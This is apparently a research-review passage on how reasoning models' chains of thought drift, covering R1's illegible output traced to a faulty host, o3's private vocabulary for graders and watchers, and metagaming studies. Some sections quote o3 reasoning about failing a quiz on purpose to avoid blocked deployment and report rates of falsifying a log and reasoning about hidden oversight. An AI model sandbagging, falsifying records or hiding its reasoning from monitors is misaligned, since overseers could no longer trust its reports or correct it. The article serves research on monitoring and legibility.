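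None of the six had a clear effect on overall accuracy. Natural switches raised it by 0.35 points and random ones by 0.27, and both 95% confidence intervals included zero. If well-chosen switches were important to good reasoning, one might expect a bigger difference between the two. However, training on reasoning examples of any kind hardly changed how the models switched, perhaps because the learning rate was very low. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how a model that had learned to switch well would perform.

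Translation practice made the models' language switching less dense and their word choice more accurate when they switched. In Amharic, Igbo, Swahili and Yoruba, accuracy rose by 1.7 points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.1), but the average over all seven languages did not improve.

Lin and Jurgens estimate that the changes in switching added 0.56 points overall, and that other effects of the training canceled this out. The estimate is valid only if the earlier associations are causal. It also depends heavily on the distilled version of R1, for which the estimated benefit was 2.2 points. For the other two models it was slightly below zero.

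### Useful switches and habits

Mixing languages probably helps somewhat, but much less than its frequency suggests. A short English term can save tokens or avoid an ambiguity, and switching to English can help a model that reasons poorly in Hindi. But most of the switches that Li and colleagues tested did not change the answer. Frequent switching may be a sign that the model is having trouble with the problem, which would explain why it is associated with errors even though blocking English can lower accuracy.

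Choosing the best language for each problem also seems to bring only small gains in mathematics. In *x1*, Ye, Feng and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B reason about the same grade school problems in English and in another language. On roughly 3% to 9% of problems, depending on the language, the model succeeded in the other language but failed in English, though a second attempt in English would have solved some of these too. After training to pick a language for each problem, the 4B model gained 1.1 points and a 32B model gained 0.45. Gains were often larger on questions about culture, where the relevant knowledge may be easier to recall in the local language.

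Studies of reasoning in a single language suggest that models forced to reason in a particular language lose accuracy partly because they aren't used to reasoning in it. Dobler and colleagues note that *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025) found accuracy losses of up to double digits when researchers forced already trained models to reason in a given language. The average gap was smaller in Dobler and colleagues' own runs, where models practiced reasoning in the prompt's language during RL. The two studies used different models and tests, so this comparison is only weak evidence that practice helps. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) similarly concludes that forcing a language works only if the model can already sustain reasoning in it.

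Researchers can partly control for this by interfering with both sides of the comparison. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) used the same prompts and inserted text to make its baseline model reason in English, the language it would have used anyway. Nobody has run such a comparison on R1-Zero. Wang and colleagues left R1-Zero out because of limited resources, and Li and colleagues counted its language switches but blocked switching only in QwQ-32B-Preview.

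## DeepSeek-R1 remeasured: when unreadable text comes from the server

Software can count switches between languages, but nonsensical prose is harder to measure. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose used a language model to grade the legibility of 14 models' reasoning, and R1 was among the less legible. A 2026 rerun used the same code but sent the questions to a different company's servers, and the nonsense disappeared. Most of R1's unreadable text therefore seems to have come from how one company ran the model, not from its training.

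### Jose's study of 14 models

Jose took questions from GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, and made them harder by removing the answer choices. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored each chain of thought for illegibility, with higher scores for text that was harder to read. The mean was 4.59 for R1-Zero, 4.30 for R1, 3.78 for Qwen's QwQ and about 3.3 for the smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. Claude models were notably more legible. In one response to a chemistry question, R1 wrote "different fates takeoffwhetherdenumg products" just before the final answer.

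Jose also found that larger models tended to write less legibly than smaller ones trained the same way, and that legibility got worse on harder questions. The explanations he discussed included steganography (hiding information in the text), leftover tokens that no longer serve a purpose, and accidents of training, all of which place the cause in the model itself.

To test whether the strange text was useful, Jose cut chains of thought off at the point where they became too illegible and had the models answer from what was left. Accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that text people can't follow was helping the models. But the cut also removes any readable reasoning that came later, so accuracy could fall even if the illegible text contributed nothing. A fairer test would also cut legible chains of thought at the same points and compare the drops in accuracy.

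### The rerun with another provider

R1's weights are public, so any company with enough hardware can offer the model. Jose reached it through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to such companies. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist had used R1 the same way and found its reasoning long but fluent. Jose's examples looked to nostalgebraist like the "token soup" that badly configured R1 servers sometimes produce, in final answers as well as in chains of thought.

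Jose had noticed that some providers returned legible reasoning. But OpenRouter labeled them as using quantized versions of R1, which store the weights at lower precision, so he favored other providers. The labels were unreliable, because in the run that seems to have produced the published R1 results, every request went to a company called Targon, which apparently used a quantized version too.

For *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), nostalgebraist ran Jose's code with Novita, another provider that stored the weights in 8 bits. Both runs used the same grader and the same 100 questions, with three responses per question.

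| R1's responses | Targon | Novita |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mean illegibility | 4.30 | 2.28 |
| Illegibility of 3 or more (%) | 79.3 | 33 |
| Illegibility of 7 or more (%) | 20.3 | 0 |
| Correct (%) | 36.6 | 40.5 |
| Partially correct (%) | 23.1 | 30.8 |
| Incorrect (%) | 40.3 | 28.8 |

No Novita response scored above 5, and only three scored 5. The problems GPT-4o cited in those three included complex chemical notation and repetitive explanations, neither of which is gibberish.

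DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own service, so nostalgebraist had no official version to compare with and used accuracy to judge which company was running the model properly. Of the 60 Targon responses that scored 7 or more for illegibility, 42 were wrong. On the questions where Targon's three responses averaged at least 7, 78% of its answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's.

That 30-point gap probably overstates the difference. It covers only questions on which Targon's responses had come out badly, and a second Targon run might have done better on some of them. The sample is also small: based on the two percentages, it could be as few as nine questions. The comparison across all 100 questions doesn't select for bad Targon responses, and Novita is still ahead by 11.5 points.

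The worst responses explain only part of that difference. If 48% of those 60 responses had been wrong instead of 70%, Targon's overall error rate would have fallen by 4 or 5 points. Whatever was wrong may also have damaged responses that GPT-4o rated as easier to read.

The rerun did not cover R1-Zero or QwQ, and DeepSeek's own report that R1-Zero mixed languages does not depend on other companies' servers. But the new result weakens some of Jose's broader findings. With a score of 2.28, R1 is more legible than its smaller distilled versions, which reverses the trend of larger models being less legible, unless those versions also ran on faulty servers. Harder questions usually lead to longer reasoning, which gives an intermittent fault more chances to appear. Anthropic controls the software that runs Claude, while anyone can host R1, so the gap between the two models may partly reflect hosting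 quality.

### How a server can produce nonsense

At each step, a server uses the model's weights to calculate a score *z<sub>i</sub>* for every token in the vocabulary. It converts the scores to probabilities and picks a token at random according to them:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

*T* is the temperature. Suppose that one sensible token has a score of 16 and 100,000 irrelevant ones each have a score of 0. At a temperature of 1, the sensible token has a 98.9% chance of being picked. If a calculation error halves its score to 8, that chance drops to 2.9%, and the server will almost always pick an irrelevant token. The model then has to continue from that token, which can make later text even less sensible. With the same error, lowering the temperature to 0.6 would raise the sensible token's chance to 86%. This may be why Jose saw fewer illegible chains of thought at low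 temperatures.

Bad rounding of the weights can cause errors this large. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) tested a public library's version of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small programming model, with its weights compressed to 2 or 3 bits each. When prompted for a function to measure the length of a string, the model produced output that began "program9 demon1 bil mess(bil is sports Audi". It solved none of 164 programming tasks. Its perplexity on ordinary text was 66,391, compared with 11.5 for the uncompressed model. A perplexity of 66,391 is equivalent to guessing at random among that many tokens.

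Patodiya then recompressed the original weights to the same level, using sample text to identify which rounding errors mattered most. The new version solved between 106 and 113 of the tasks. The same trained model can therefore produce either gibberish or working code, depending on how its weights are compressed.

8-bit storage alone can't explain Targon's problem, because Novita also used 8 bits. Nobody has publicly identified the cause, but one possibility is a badly formatted prompt. Patodiya found two copies of an older DeepSeek coding model that lacked the template for marking where each speaker's turn begins. The copies solved 16 and 18 of the 164 tasks without the template, and 98 and 101 once they had the right one.

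Model developers' own servers can fail too. InfoQ (2025) reported that a misconfiguration at Anthropic caused token generation errors in several Claude models in late August and early September 2025. A separate compiler bug disrupted the selection of likely tokens for Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic's incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), confirms that the company found and fixed the causes. A researcher who collected Claude's reasoning in those weeks could have mistaken these faults for a change in the model.

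Jose observed that R1's answers were coherent even when its reasoning wasn't. A server fault could still produce this pattern, even though it should affect both, because answers are much shorter. If a fault hit one token in every 1,000 at random, 99% of 5,000-token chains of thought would contain at least one bad token, compared with 26% of 300-token answers.

Unlike garbling caused by a server, drift learned in training is in the weights, so it should appear on every server that runs them correctly, and the same words should recur. OpenAI's o3 repeatedly uses "vantage" and "illusions", whereas the stray words in R1's garbled responses seem to have little in common. The most direct way to tell the two causes apart is to send the same prompts to several providers.

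Without such a test, server errors can look like strong evidence that RL produced something new. A faulty server could output a string such as "takeoffwhetherdenumg" even when running a model trained without RL. But because the string presumably has no precedent in human text or in samples from the base model, it would seem to be a product of RL.

### What Jose conceded and what he defends

Jose called the rerun "pretty convincing" and agreed that bad server setups had contaminated his results and that some of the paper's claims therefore lacked good evidence. He said he should have tested the model's ability with each provider instead of relying on OpenRouter's labels. He also acknowledged that GPT-4o had given too high an illegibility score to some reasoning that was merely hard to follow, though he thought this was a smaller problem.

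He still thinks that models get some use out of illegible reasoning. His main argument is that illegible text can help a model even if legible text would help more. Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of problems if it stops when its reasoning becomes illegible, 30% if it continues illegibly, and 50% if it continues in clear prose. People who monitor the model would still have reason to worry, because it would be benefiting from text they can't read.

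The two researchers mostly agree on this point. nostalgebraist had meant only that the nonsense was worse than legible reasoning would have been. nostalgebraist also suspects that R1 would have done about as well if it had stopped when the nonsense began, but did not test this. Jose's truncation result is only weak evidence against that suspicion because it lacks a comparison group of legible chains.

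Jose also pointed to an experiment where he sampled 100 responses to each of 100 questions. Overall, legibility had very little correlation with correctness, although the two were correlated, positively or negatively, on many individual questions. Comparing responses to the same question removes the effect of difficulty, so the weak overall correlation is some evidence that illegible reasoning did little harm. It doesn't show that such reasoning helped, and with 100 questions, some would show a correlation by chance. Jose thinks his results for Qwen models depend less on the provider, but he isn't confident.

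### Checking the provider and the grader

Testing each provider's accuracy, as Jose now recommends, would catch a badly broken server but could miss a fault like Targon's. Targon and Novita differed by only 3.9 points in their share of fully correct answers, about the size of the sampling error with 300 responses from each. The fault shows up clearly only in the share of completely wrong answers.

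In *Ventor-QTest*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a similar limitation when they sent the same short prompts many times to DeepSeek's own service and six outside providers of a DeepSeek model, then compared how often each output appeared. All six providers differed from the official service, but the size of the difference had little relation to accuracy on GPQA Diamond. A provider can therefore pass an accuracy test while changing the model's wording, which legibility studies measure.

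But a large difference can also come from a harmless change of prompt template, according to *DiFR* (2025), which compared several providers of a small Llama model with a reference copy. Providers don't always explain what they have changed. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) examined nine companies that hosted Llama models in 2024, and only two disclosed optimizations that alter the output.

Published transcripts make such problems much easier to find. Jose had released his code, settings, responses and a record of which provider handled each request. The settings allowed a second provider, so only that record could confirm that every request had gone to Targon. The released data also didn't match all of the paper's figures. The paper reports that 29.4% of R1's responses were in the most illegible group, but nostalgebraist counted 20.3% and could not reproduce the higher number from any of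 the released runs.

By reading transcripts, nostalgebraist also caught a problem in the first attempt at the rerun. Some requests had gone to Microsoft's Azure, and many of those responses had no final answer, apparently because the model ran out of space while still reasoning. nostalgebraist discarded that run and used only Novita.

The grader also needs checking. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) reports difficulty reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and problems with using a language model as the judge. Illegibility scores varied between graders, and Chinese words may have raised them even when the words made sense in context. If so, the grader would score ordinary language mixing as nonsense. Testing the grader on fluent Chinese reasoning, dense chemistry and deliberately scrambled text would show whether only the scrambled text gets a bad score.

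### Weak-to-strong legibility

Another approach is to measure whether a weaker model can make use of the reasoning. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models on competition mathematics, GPQA science questions and logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They gave progressively longer opening portions to two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, which had to finish the problem. The main measure, called first-order transfer utility, is the small models' average accuracy over all these portions:

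$$\mathrm{FOTU} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\mu(x)$$

Here *μ(x)* is their accuracy after seeing the first *x* percent of the steps, and *X* is the set of percentages tested. If accuracy were 20% after a quarter of the reasoning, 50% after half and 80% after three quarters, the average would be 50%. The researchers used only chains of thought that led to correct answers.

R1 ranked third of the 12 models, behind Kimi-K2-Thinking and OpenReasoning-32B. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model, at 81%, but ranked eleventh. Kimi-K2-Thinking and R1 were the next most accurate after the two GPT-OSS models, and both ranked in the top three, so Roytburg and colleagues overstate the pattern when they say that the best-performing models rank lowest. Across all the models, the correlation between accuracy and transfer utility was −0.39.

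R1 ranks high partly because it writes long, repetitive chains of thought that leave out fewer steps, while GPT-OSS-120B is concise. Adjusting for length changed the rankings somewhat, but they still had a correlation of 0.73 with the originals. The researchers also checked whether models scored well just by stating the answer early. Removing every portion that already contained the answer made little difference.

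Transfer utility also predicted how well a small model could check mathematical reasoning. The researchers inserted errors into mathematical solutions and had Phi-3-Mini judge which were wrong. The higher a model's transfer utility, the more often Phi-3-Mini was right when it flagged a solution as wrong (a rank correlation of 0.90). On GPQA, the relationship disappeared after adjusting for length, probably because small models don't know enough science to check the facts. GPQA is also the test Jose used, so R1's good rank there doesn't show that its reasoning is easy to monitor.

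The measure can't replace a grader that looks for nonsense, because it also penalizes clear prose that skips steps. The researchers also didn't test whether people find the same chains of thought easy to follow. They left out GPT-5, Claude and Gemini because those models' developers provide only summaries of the reasoning, and a summary may read well even when the original does not.

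## OpenAI's o3: ordinary words with private meanings

The same few odd words recur in o3's reasoning across many tasks and several versions of the model, so a faulty server probably isn't their source. OpenAI shows users only summaries of that reasoning, so most public knowledge of these words comes from researchers who have read the full text. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) compares versions of o3 saved at different points in its capability training, the RL that improves its problem solving. These versions all predate o3's safety training, so they help show which oddities came from which stage. Schoen works at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, and Nitishinskaya works at OpenAI.

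### Two overlapping vocabularies

Words such as "watchers", "scoreboard", "aggregator" and "Redwood" usually contribute to o3's reasoning, and the context often shows that they refer to whoever or whatever might check the model's work. "Disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadow" are harder to interpret and often appear in loops such as "disclaim disclaim illusions".

Words from the loops can be meaningful elsewhere, though. In *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, the model could follow either its instructions or a hint about what would earn a reward. One version of the prompt included a warning that people would review the model's reasoning if it used the hint. Late in capability training, o3 wrote about this warning, "maybe they purposely disclaim but not actually review, due to huge dataset." "Disclaim" seems to mean "give a warning" here, which is close to the meaning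 of the ordinary noun "disclaimer". In another chain of thought, o3 wrote that a developer's instruction "overshadows" a user's because it ranks higher, where most people would write "overrides".

Other uses are somewhere between a private meaning and no meaning. Schoen quoted one in the LessWrong discussion of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. The model had been told that a high score on a test would stop its deployment. It reasoned that testers could not tell a cunning model that failed on purpose from an incompetent one. It went on, "But overshadow parted illusions: The typical model (ChatGPT) is high performance", and concluded that a low score would show cunning. The argument is easy to follow without the three words after "But", which may add something for the model but add nothing obvious to the sentence.

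The odd words are also common. One commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours* pointed to an earlier paper by Schoen and others on training models not to scheme, which reported that "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as in web text. If "overshadow" makes up one in five million words on the web, it would make up 1.2% of the words in the most affected set of responses. The odd words were more common on GPQA's science questions than in tests of deceptive behavior. Another participant had guessed that the published examples were roughly the strangest one in a thousand. After seeing these figures, the participant withdrew the guess but still pointed out that outsiders can't choose which chains of thought they see.

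According to *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Schoen, use of both groups of words rose sharply during capability training, and faster on GPQA than on tests related to alignment. The words' meanings varied with context and never became fixed, so a reader can't rely on a list of translations.

### Measuring a change of meaning

Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied what they call metagaming, reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the task as presented. For example, a model is metagaming if it reasons about whether hidden tests will run on its code when the task doesn't mention any.

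The tests used five scenarios. In one, the model submits answers to a private survey and must then give a copy to a safety board that can deny it upgrades. In another, it records readings above a permitted limit and could falsify the log. The others are a coding task that is impossible to complete, a quiz where a high score has unwelcome consequences, and a repeated prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI had no principled reason for combining these five and initially chose them for technical convenience, but they cover fairly different tasks and incentives.

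At each checkpoint, the researchers measured how often the model used the words "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator", and how often each word referred to something outside the scenario. In the log test, for example, a plant manager would be inside the scenario, while a program that scores the model's response would be outside it. All four words were rare early in the run. As training continued, the model used them more often, and a growing share of the uses referred to something outside the scenario.

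Frequency and meaning should be measured separately because a word can become more common without changing its meaning. Suppose a model at first writes "scoreboard" 10 times per million tokens, and 2 of those uses refer to a hidden grader. Later it writes the word 100 times per million tokens, and 80 uses refer to the grader. A word count would show the tenfold increase but not the rise from 20% to 80% in the share of uses with the unusual meaning. The tenfold increase is grade 2 evidence, a known form becoming more frequent. The change in what the word refers to is closer to grade 3, a known word gaining a new meaning.

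In the log test, the share of responses with metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant. Longer responses therefore probably don't explain the trend, though they may explain the increase in some of the self-correcting words that DeepSeek counted in R1-Zero.

In the quiz scenario, the model was told that it was in an evaluation and that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment. Its reasoning about being evaluated rose significantly over the run. There was no such rise in a second version, where scoring below the same threshold would block deployment. This suggests that the model's references to oversight depended on the situation and were not just filler.

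But a growing share of references to graders doesn't prove that a word's meaning changed, because the model was also reasoning about graders more. Over the same run, the share of responses to alignment tests in which the model explicitly mentioned being in one rose from 2% to 20.6%. The problem is clearest with "reward", which is already the standard term for what a model receives in RL, so the model could use it in that sense more often without giving it a new meaning.

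"Watchers" is only slightly better evidence of a new meaning, since English speakers already use it for people who keep watch. "Scoreboard" is a metaphor that a human writer might also invent. "Aggregator" is the most convincing of the four, because few people would use it for a system that grades or monitors them.

For a stricter test, researchers could collect every passage about a hidden grader at each checkpoint and count how often the model used each term for it. If "aggregator" replaced "grader" in later checkpoints, the model would have changed its vocabulary as well as its subject.

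In *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, nostalgebraist, who reran the R1 legibility study, also disputes the line between what is inside and outside a scenario. nostalgebraist argues that the idea of a scenario's "narrative" makes little sense for a language model, because the model receives text that somebody produced for some reason, and any capable model will consider that reason. On this view, the test's author is as much a part of the situation as the characters in it.

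Schoen agreed that the concepts need better definitions, but thinks it makes a meaningful difference when a model reasons about monitoring that its task never mentions. If the researchers applied the same rule at every checkpoint, borderline cases would make the percentages in the word counts less precise but wouldn't obviously make them rise steadily. Borderline cases could cause a rise if they were more common in later chains of thought, which is possible because the reasoning became more elaborate.

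Outsiders also can't sample the base model, which differs from an early checkpoint, to see whether it sometimes called a grader an "aggregator". The evidence therefore supports the claim that capability training made some unusual meanings much more common, but it is weaker evidence that the training created them.

Some researchers think even that makes the change sound too dramatic. 1a3orn argues that new jargon is far from a new language. Schoen thinks the shifts go well beyond giving words slightly more formal meanings, though he doesn't claim that o3 invented a language. Both could be right about different words, since the meaning of "watchers" has changed much less than that of "Redwood".

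### "Redwood" and "Myself"

Redwood Research is a real organization that studies AI safety. METR, which evaluates AI models' abilities, noticed that GPT-5 sometimes realized it was being evaluated but wrongly attributed the test to organizations such as Redwood. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that the model may not have been mistaken about who ran the test, because it seems to use "Redwood" for almost anything related to AI safety or evaluation.

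In the five scenarios, the o3 version studied used "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". The rate reached about 0.35 per 1,000 tokens, according to the commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours* who cited the figure for "overshadow". At that rate, a long chain of thought could easily contain several mentions. Most were loosely connected with deception, evaluation or alignment. Some appeared next to names such as "PharmaQualityBot" and "Mine Safety", usually when the model was recalling similar tasks that it may have made up.

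Company names also become general terms in human language, as "Hoover" did for vacuum cleaners in Britain. Human text about AI safety tests often mentions Redwood, so the model had probably learned the association before RL. Using the name for tests unrelated to the organization goes beyond that association. But the published figures for "Redwood" compare scenarios, not checkpoints, so they are weaker evidence than the figures for "aggregator" that the meaning changed during training.

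"Myself" is harder to classify. The model often capitalizes it in the middle of a sentence and uses it where English needs "I", as in "Myself want to pass (complete tasks)". In the quiz scenario, the model wrote "Myself (analysis channel) is internal". OpenAI's models write their reasoning in a part of the output called the analysis channel and their answers in a separate one.

Schoen's impression is that "Myself" often refers to the author of the reasoning, as distinct from ChatGPT, the assistant that gives the answer. He found the clearest examples in the prisoner's dilemma, though OpenAI released few of those chains of thought. nostalgebraist considered the same interpretation but became less sure of it, because "I" or "we" could replace most uses of the word. The quiz example supports both readings, because the model linked "Myself" to the analysis channel but soon afterward wrote "Myself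 as ChatGPT", which treats "Myself" and ChatGPT as the same.

The capitalized "Myself" is clearly a change in usage, but it may not be a change in meaning. The model's instructions routinely begin with the statement that it is ChatGPT, so its frequent mentions of ChatGPT may not reflect a consistent distinction between two characters. Researchers could test this by replacing each "Myself" with "I" and asking readers whether any sentence had lost information.

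### Why the terms took so long to find

The researchers had an automatic way to find odd words. They compared how often each word appeared in chains of thought with how often it appeared in general web text, and looked for extreme differences:

$$\text{overrepresentation} = \frac{\text{frequency in chains of thought}}{\text{frequency in web text}}$$

Comparing word frequencies in the chains of thought with those on the web works well for "overshadow" but badly for a word that is unusual only in what it refers to. If "scoreboard" were three times as common in the chains of thought as on the web, it would still rank far below many technical terms that are common because the model is working on technical problems. The method would miss "scoreboard" even if every use referred to a hidden grader.

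The researchers needed extensive manual review to spot words with private meanings. To find "scoreboard", for example, a reader has to notice that the model mentions one in a scenario that doesn't have one. The researchers could search for the word only after they knew about it, so the known examples are probably not a complete list.

Private meanings also make it harder to tell why a model acted as it did. Schoen wrote in the discussion of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that the reasoning is so long, so nonlinear and so dependent on the model's own vocabulary that it fits many incompatible explanations, so the researchers published some chains of thought in full. If "they" and "watchers" could mean a character in the scenario, a monitor at OpenAI or the training process, a sentence using them can look like ordinary caution or like an attempt to get a higher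 reward, and readers may choose the interpretation they already expected.

### Repetition after safety training

Schoen at first thought that capability training had caused all the degraded text in o3's reasoning. He changed his mind after seeing chains of thought from before safety training. In a comment on *The unintelligibility is ours*, he wrote that safety training seemed "largely responsible" for the increase in loops like "disclaim disclaim illusions", though new terms and new meanings were already present before it. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* similarly describes the loops as less frequent before safety training than in the released o3.

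The order of training makes this explanation plausible. The late checkpoint in these studies is roughly the model that entered safety training, so there was probably little other training in between. OpenAI's safety training also acts directly on the chain of thought because it includes SFT on examples of reasoning, whereas a reward for correct answers affects the wording only indirectly.

Whether SFT on reasoning makes the text more normal depends on the examples. DeepSeek used it to make R1 more readable than R1-Zero. Sullivan and Koller's theorem puts an upper bound on drift under SFT, but that doesn't guarantee readable text, especially if the examples are themselves odd. OpenAI's examples are not public, so outsiders can't check whether they contained loops.

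Given this finding, the most famous examples can't show what capability training does on its own, because the released o3 that produced these loops had also been through safety training. In the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, one participant attributed a string like "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" to slow language drift, arguing that nothing gave o3 a reason to keep writing like a person. That explanation would be reasonable for a model trained only with RL for correct answers.

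Some of the strange text appeared before safety training, including the chain of thought with "overshadow parted illusions" and sentences such as "They can inspect vantage of conversation". Capability training had already made the odd words common, and safety training then seems to have made the model much more likely to repeat them. nostalgebraist found that the earlier samples lacked the loops but still seemed less legible than the reasoning of any other company's model.

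Semantic drift and degenerate repetition call for different kinds of evidence. A rising share of uses with a new meaning is evidence of semantic drift during capability RL. A loop in the released model is evidence of degenerate repetition, but either capability RL or later training could have caused it. Because of that later training, even a long string that appears nowhere in human text would not be strong grade 4 evidence that capability RL had produced something new.

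Schoen's comparison is limited because OpenAI has released only a few full chains of thought from before safety training, so outsiders can't measure how often loops occur in the two versions on the same prompts. The comparison also can't show which part of safety training was responsible. The best test would be to take the late checkpoint, apply SFT alone to one copy and the remaining safety training to another, and count the loops in each.

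Safety training also changed how often o3 reasoned about graders, and the direction depended on the scenario. OpenAI gives these rates for three of the tests:

| Scenario | Metagaming before safety training (%) | Metagaming in released o3 (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1 | 58.3 |
| Falsifying a log | 54.9 | 2.7 |
| Quiz with a reason to fail | 23.5 | 54.5 |

In the log test, bad behavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7% of responses, and metagaming fell too. The researchers don't yet know whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. A model could also replace "watchers" with a term that nobody noticed, and a search for the old word would then show a decline even though the reasoning had not changed.

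### Asking the models about their own words

One user tested whether o3 would react to its own odd words in a prompt, as one might expect if it had clear private meanings for them. The user added phrases such as "disclaim marinade disclaim illusions" to a request for a sudoku puzzle, and the reasoning that ChatGPT displayed addressed the puzzle without mentioning them. When the user inserted "glitch quantum glitch syntax" instead, the displayed reasoning described the phrase as a stylistic choice. Another user saw the same pattern with GPT-5, which shares some of o3's odd words, but had not tested it rigorously.

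The contrast was less clear when someone else repeated the test. Given the prompt with "glitch", o3 made only a passing remark about using fewer digits "for a more glitchy feel". The user then tried "renounce sauce renounce visions", which is similar in meaning to some of the odd words. In its displayed reasoning, o3 briefly suggested that the user might not want references. So o3 can largely ignore other nonsense as well as its own. Unlike "disclaim", "glitch" is also a possible theme for a puzzle.

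Both users could see only a summary of the reasoning, which may have left out a long discussion of the strange words. Models also learn from web pages full of stray text, which is usually best ignored, so a model could pass over "disclaim marinade" without treating the words as special.

Asking the model for a definition works no better. METR often saw "marinade" in GPT-5's reasoning, including the phrase "we also must ensure marinade", but could not work out what it meant. When a user showed GPT-5 this passage, it answered that "marinade" was its shorthand for a requirement that must be "baked into" the solution, a plausible meaning that anyone could guess from "must ensure". Another person who asked similar questions several times got many unrelated answers. The model was in a new conversation and had no record of what it had computed when it wrote the word, so it may have been guessing.

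nostalgebraist tried a more direct approach. The prompt was a string of eight of o3's odd words, beginning "marinade parted illusions", and o3 had to keep thinking until it had worked out what they meant. The model counted letters, rearranged initials and tried a simple cipher. It then fell into a loop and wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times, using the very words it was trying to explain, without any sign of noticing the connection.

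This striking result doesn't show that the words have no function. Schoen argues that o3 handles a user's text and its own reasoning as separate channels, so it might fail to explain a word in a prompt but still use it while reasoning. The experiment is better evidence that the loops have no function, since it is hard to see what a fourteenth copy of a phrase could add to the first thirteen.

To find out whether the words matter, researchers would need to delete them from o3's reasoning, let the model continue, and compare its answers with those from runs where they deleted ordinary words instead. Users can't edit o3's reasoning, and they can't substitute OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, because Schoen and his colleagues did not find the odd vocabulary in that model.

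## Later OpenAI models and Claude: inherited style and compressed notes

Some of o3's odd words, including "marinade" and "Redwood", also appeared in the reasoning of its successor, GPT-5. Either GPT-5 learned these habits from text that o3 had written, or OpenAI's training produced them again.

Later OpenAI models varied in how strange their reasoning was. nostalgebraist found GPT-5.1's reasoning less odd than o3's and more like Claude's. Schoen agrees that the newer GPT-5 models reason more in the tone of a helpful assistant, though he suspects that OpenAI's training pushed them toward it. But GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February 2026, often mixed other languages into its English reasoning.

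### Foreign words in GPT-5.3-Codex

Apollo Research tested a near-final version of GPT-5.3-Codex for deception and sabotage, and measured how much of its reasoning was in non-Latin scripts. OpenAI published the results in the model's system card, the safety report released with it. The last column of the table shows what each percentage amounts to in a chain of thought of 5,000 tokens.

| Model | Reasoning tokens in non-Latin script (%) | Tokens per 5,000 |
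|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 0.016 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 (a version called Robin Alpha) | 0.012 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.55 | 27.5 |

The rate for GPT-5.3-Codex was 34 times GPT-5's, though still less than 1% of the text. Counting by script misses French and Indonesian words, which use the Latin alphabet, so the true amount of mixing may be higher.

Apollo reports that the foreign words often made sense in context, replacing an English word in an otherwise English passage. In a made-up example, a sentence about a failing test uses the Russian word for "boundary" instead of the English one. QwQ-32B-Preview similarly put single English terms into Chinese sentences. Unlike the stray words in R1's garbled responses, the words Apollo found often fit the surrounding text, so a server fault is an unlikely explanation for them.

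Sensible substitutions fit the amplification view well. A model that has learned from multilingual text that two words mean the same thing probably already gives the foreign one some probability, so RL only has to raise it. But GPT-5 had also been through RL, so its low rate can't replace a count in the base model, and the increase is only grade 2 evidence.

Schoen has described non-Latin syllables in the middle of words in GPT-5.3-Codex. Few people write like that, so these hybrids would be better evidence of novelty than whole-word substitutions. But they may be less unusual for a language model than for a reader, because many tokens are only pieces of words and a model can switch scripts between any two tokens.

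The foreign words were also more frequent when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops. Foreign words and loops may both occur when the model's next-word predictions are uncertain, as Command R's were when it slipped from Chinese into English. Nobody has published a measurement of this uncertainty for GPT-5.3-Codex.

Loops can also distort the rate, because a count of tokens includes every repetition. In 100 chains of thought of 5,000 tokens each, a single loop containing 2,750 non-Latin tokens would produce a rate of 0.55% even if the other 99 had none. Apollo says that the model often used foreign words, which makes such an extreme case unlikely. Still, the share of chains of thought with at least one switch would better measure how widespread language switching was. The rate in everyday programming could also be quite different, since o3's odd vocabulary was more common on science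 questions than in tests of deceptive behavior.

### How one model inherits another's style

A new model trained on an older model's chains of thought, during mid-training or SFT, learns their phrasing as well as their mathematics. For example, most of Kou and colleagues' fine-tuned models learned to use "wait" this way.

Suppose an old model writes "overshadow" 500 times per million tokens, while the word appears 0.2 times per million on the web. A new model that imitates the old one well will use it about 500 times per million before its own RL begins. If RL then doesn't change the rate, the word will still be 2,500 times as common in the finished model's output as on the web, and anyone comparing the two may attribute the difference to RL. Comparing the new model just before and just after its RL would show no change.

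Filtering the old model's reasoning would help, but probably not completely. If a developer removed nine in ten uses of "overshadow", the new model would start out using it about 50 times per million tokens, still 250 times the web rate. In the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, one participant suggested that something like this may have happened at OpenAI. Almost all of o3's transcripts contained some oddity, so even a filtered set could have carried a few of its habits into the GPT-5 models. A filter can easily catch "disclaim disclaim illusions", but it may miss a sentence that uses "scoreboard" to mean a hidden grader, because the sentence looks normal.

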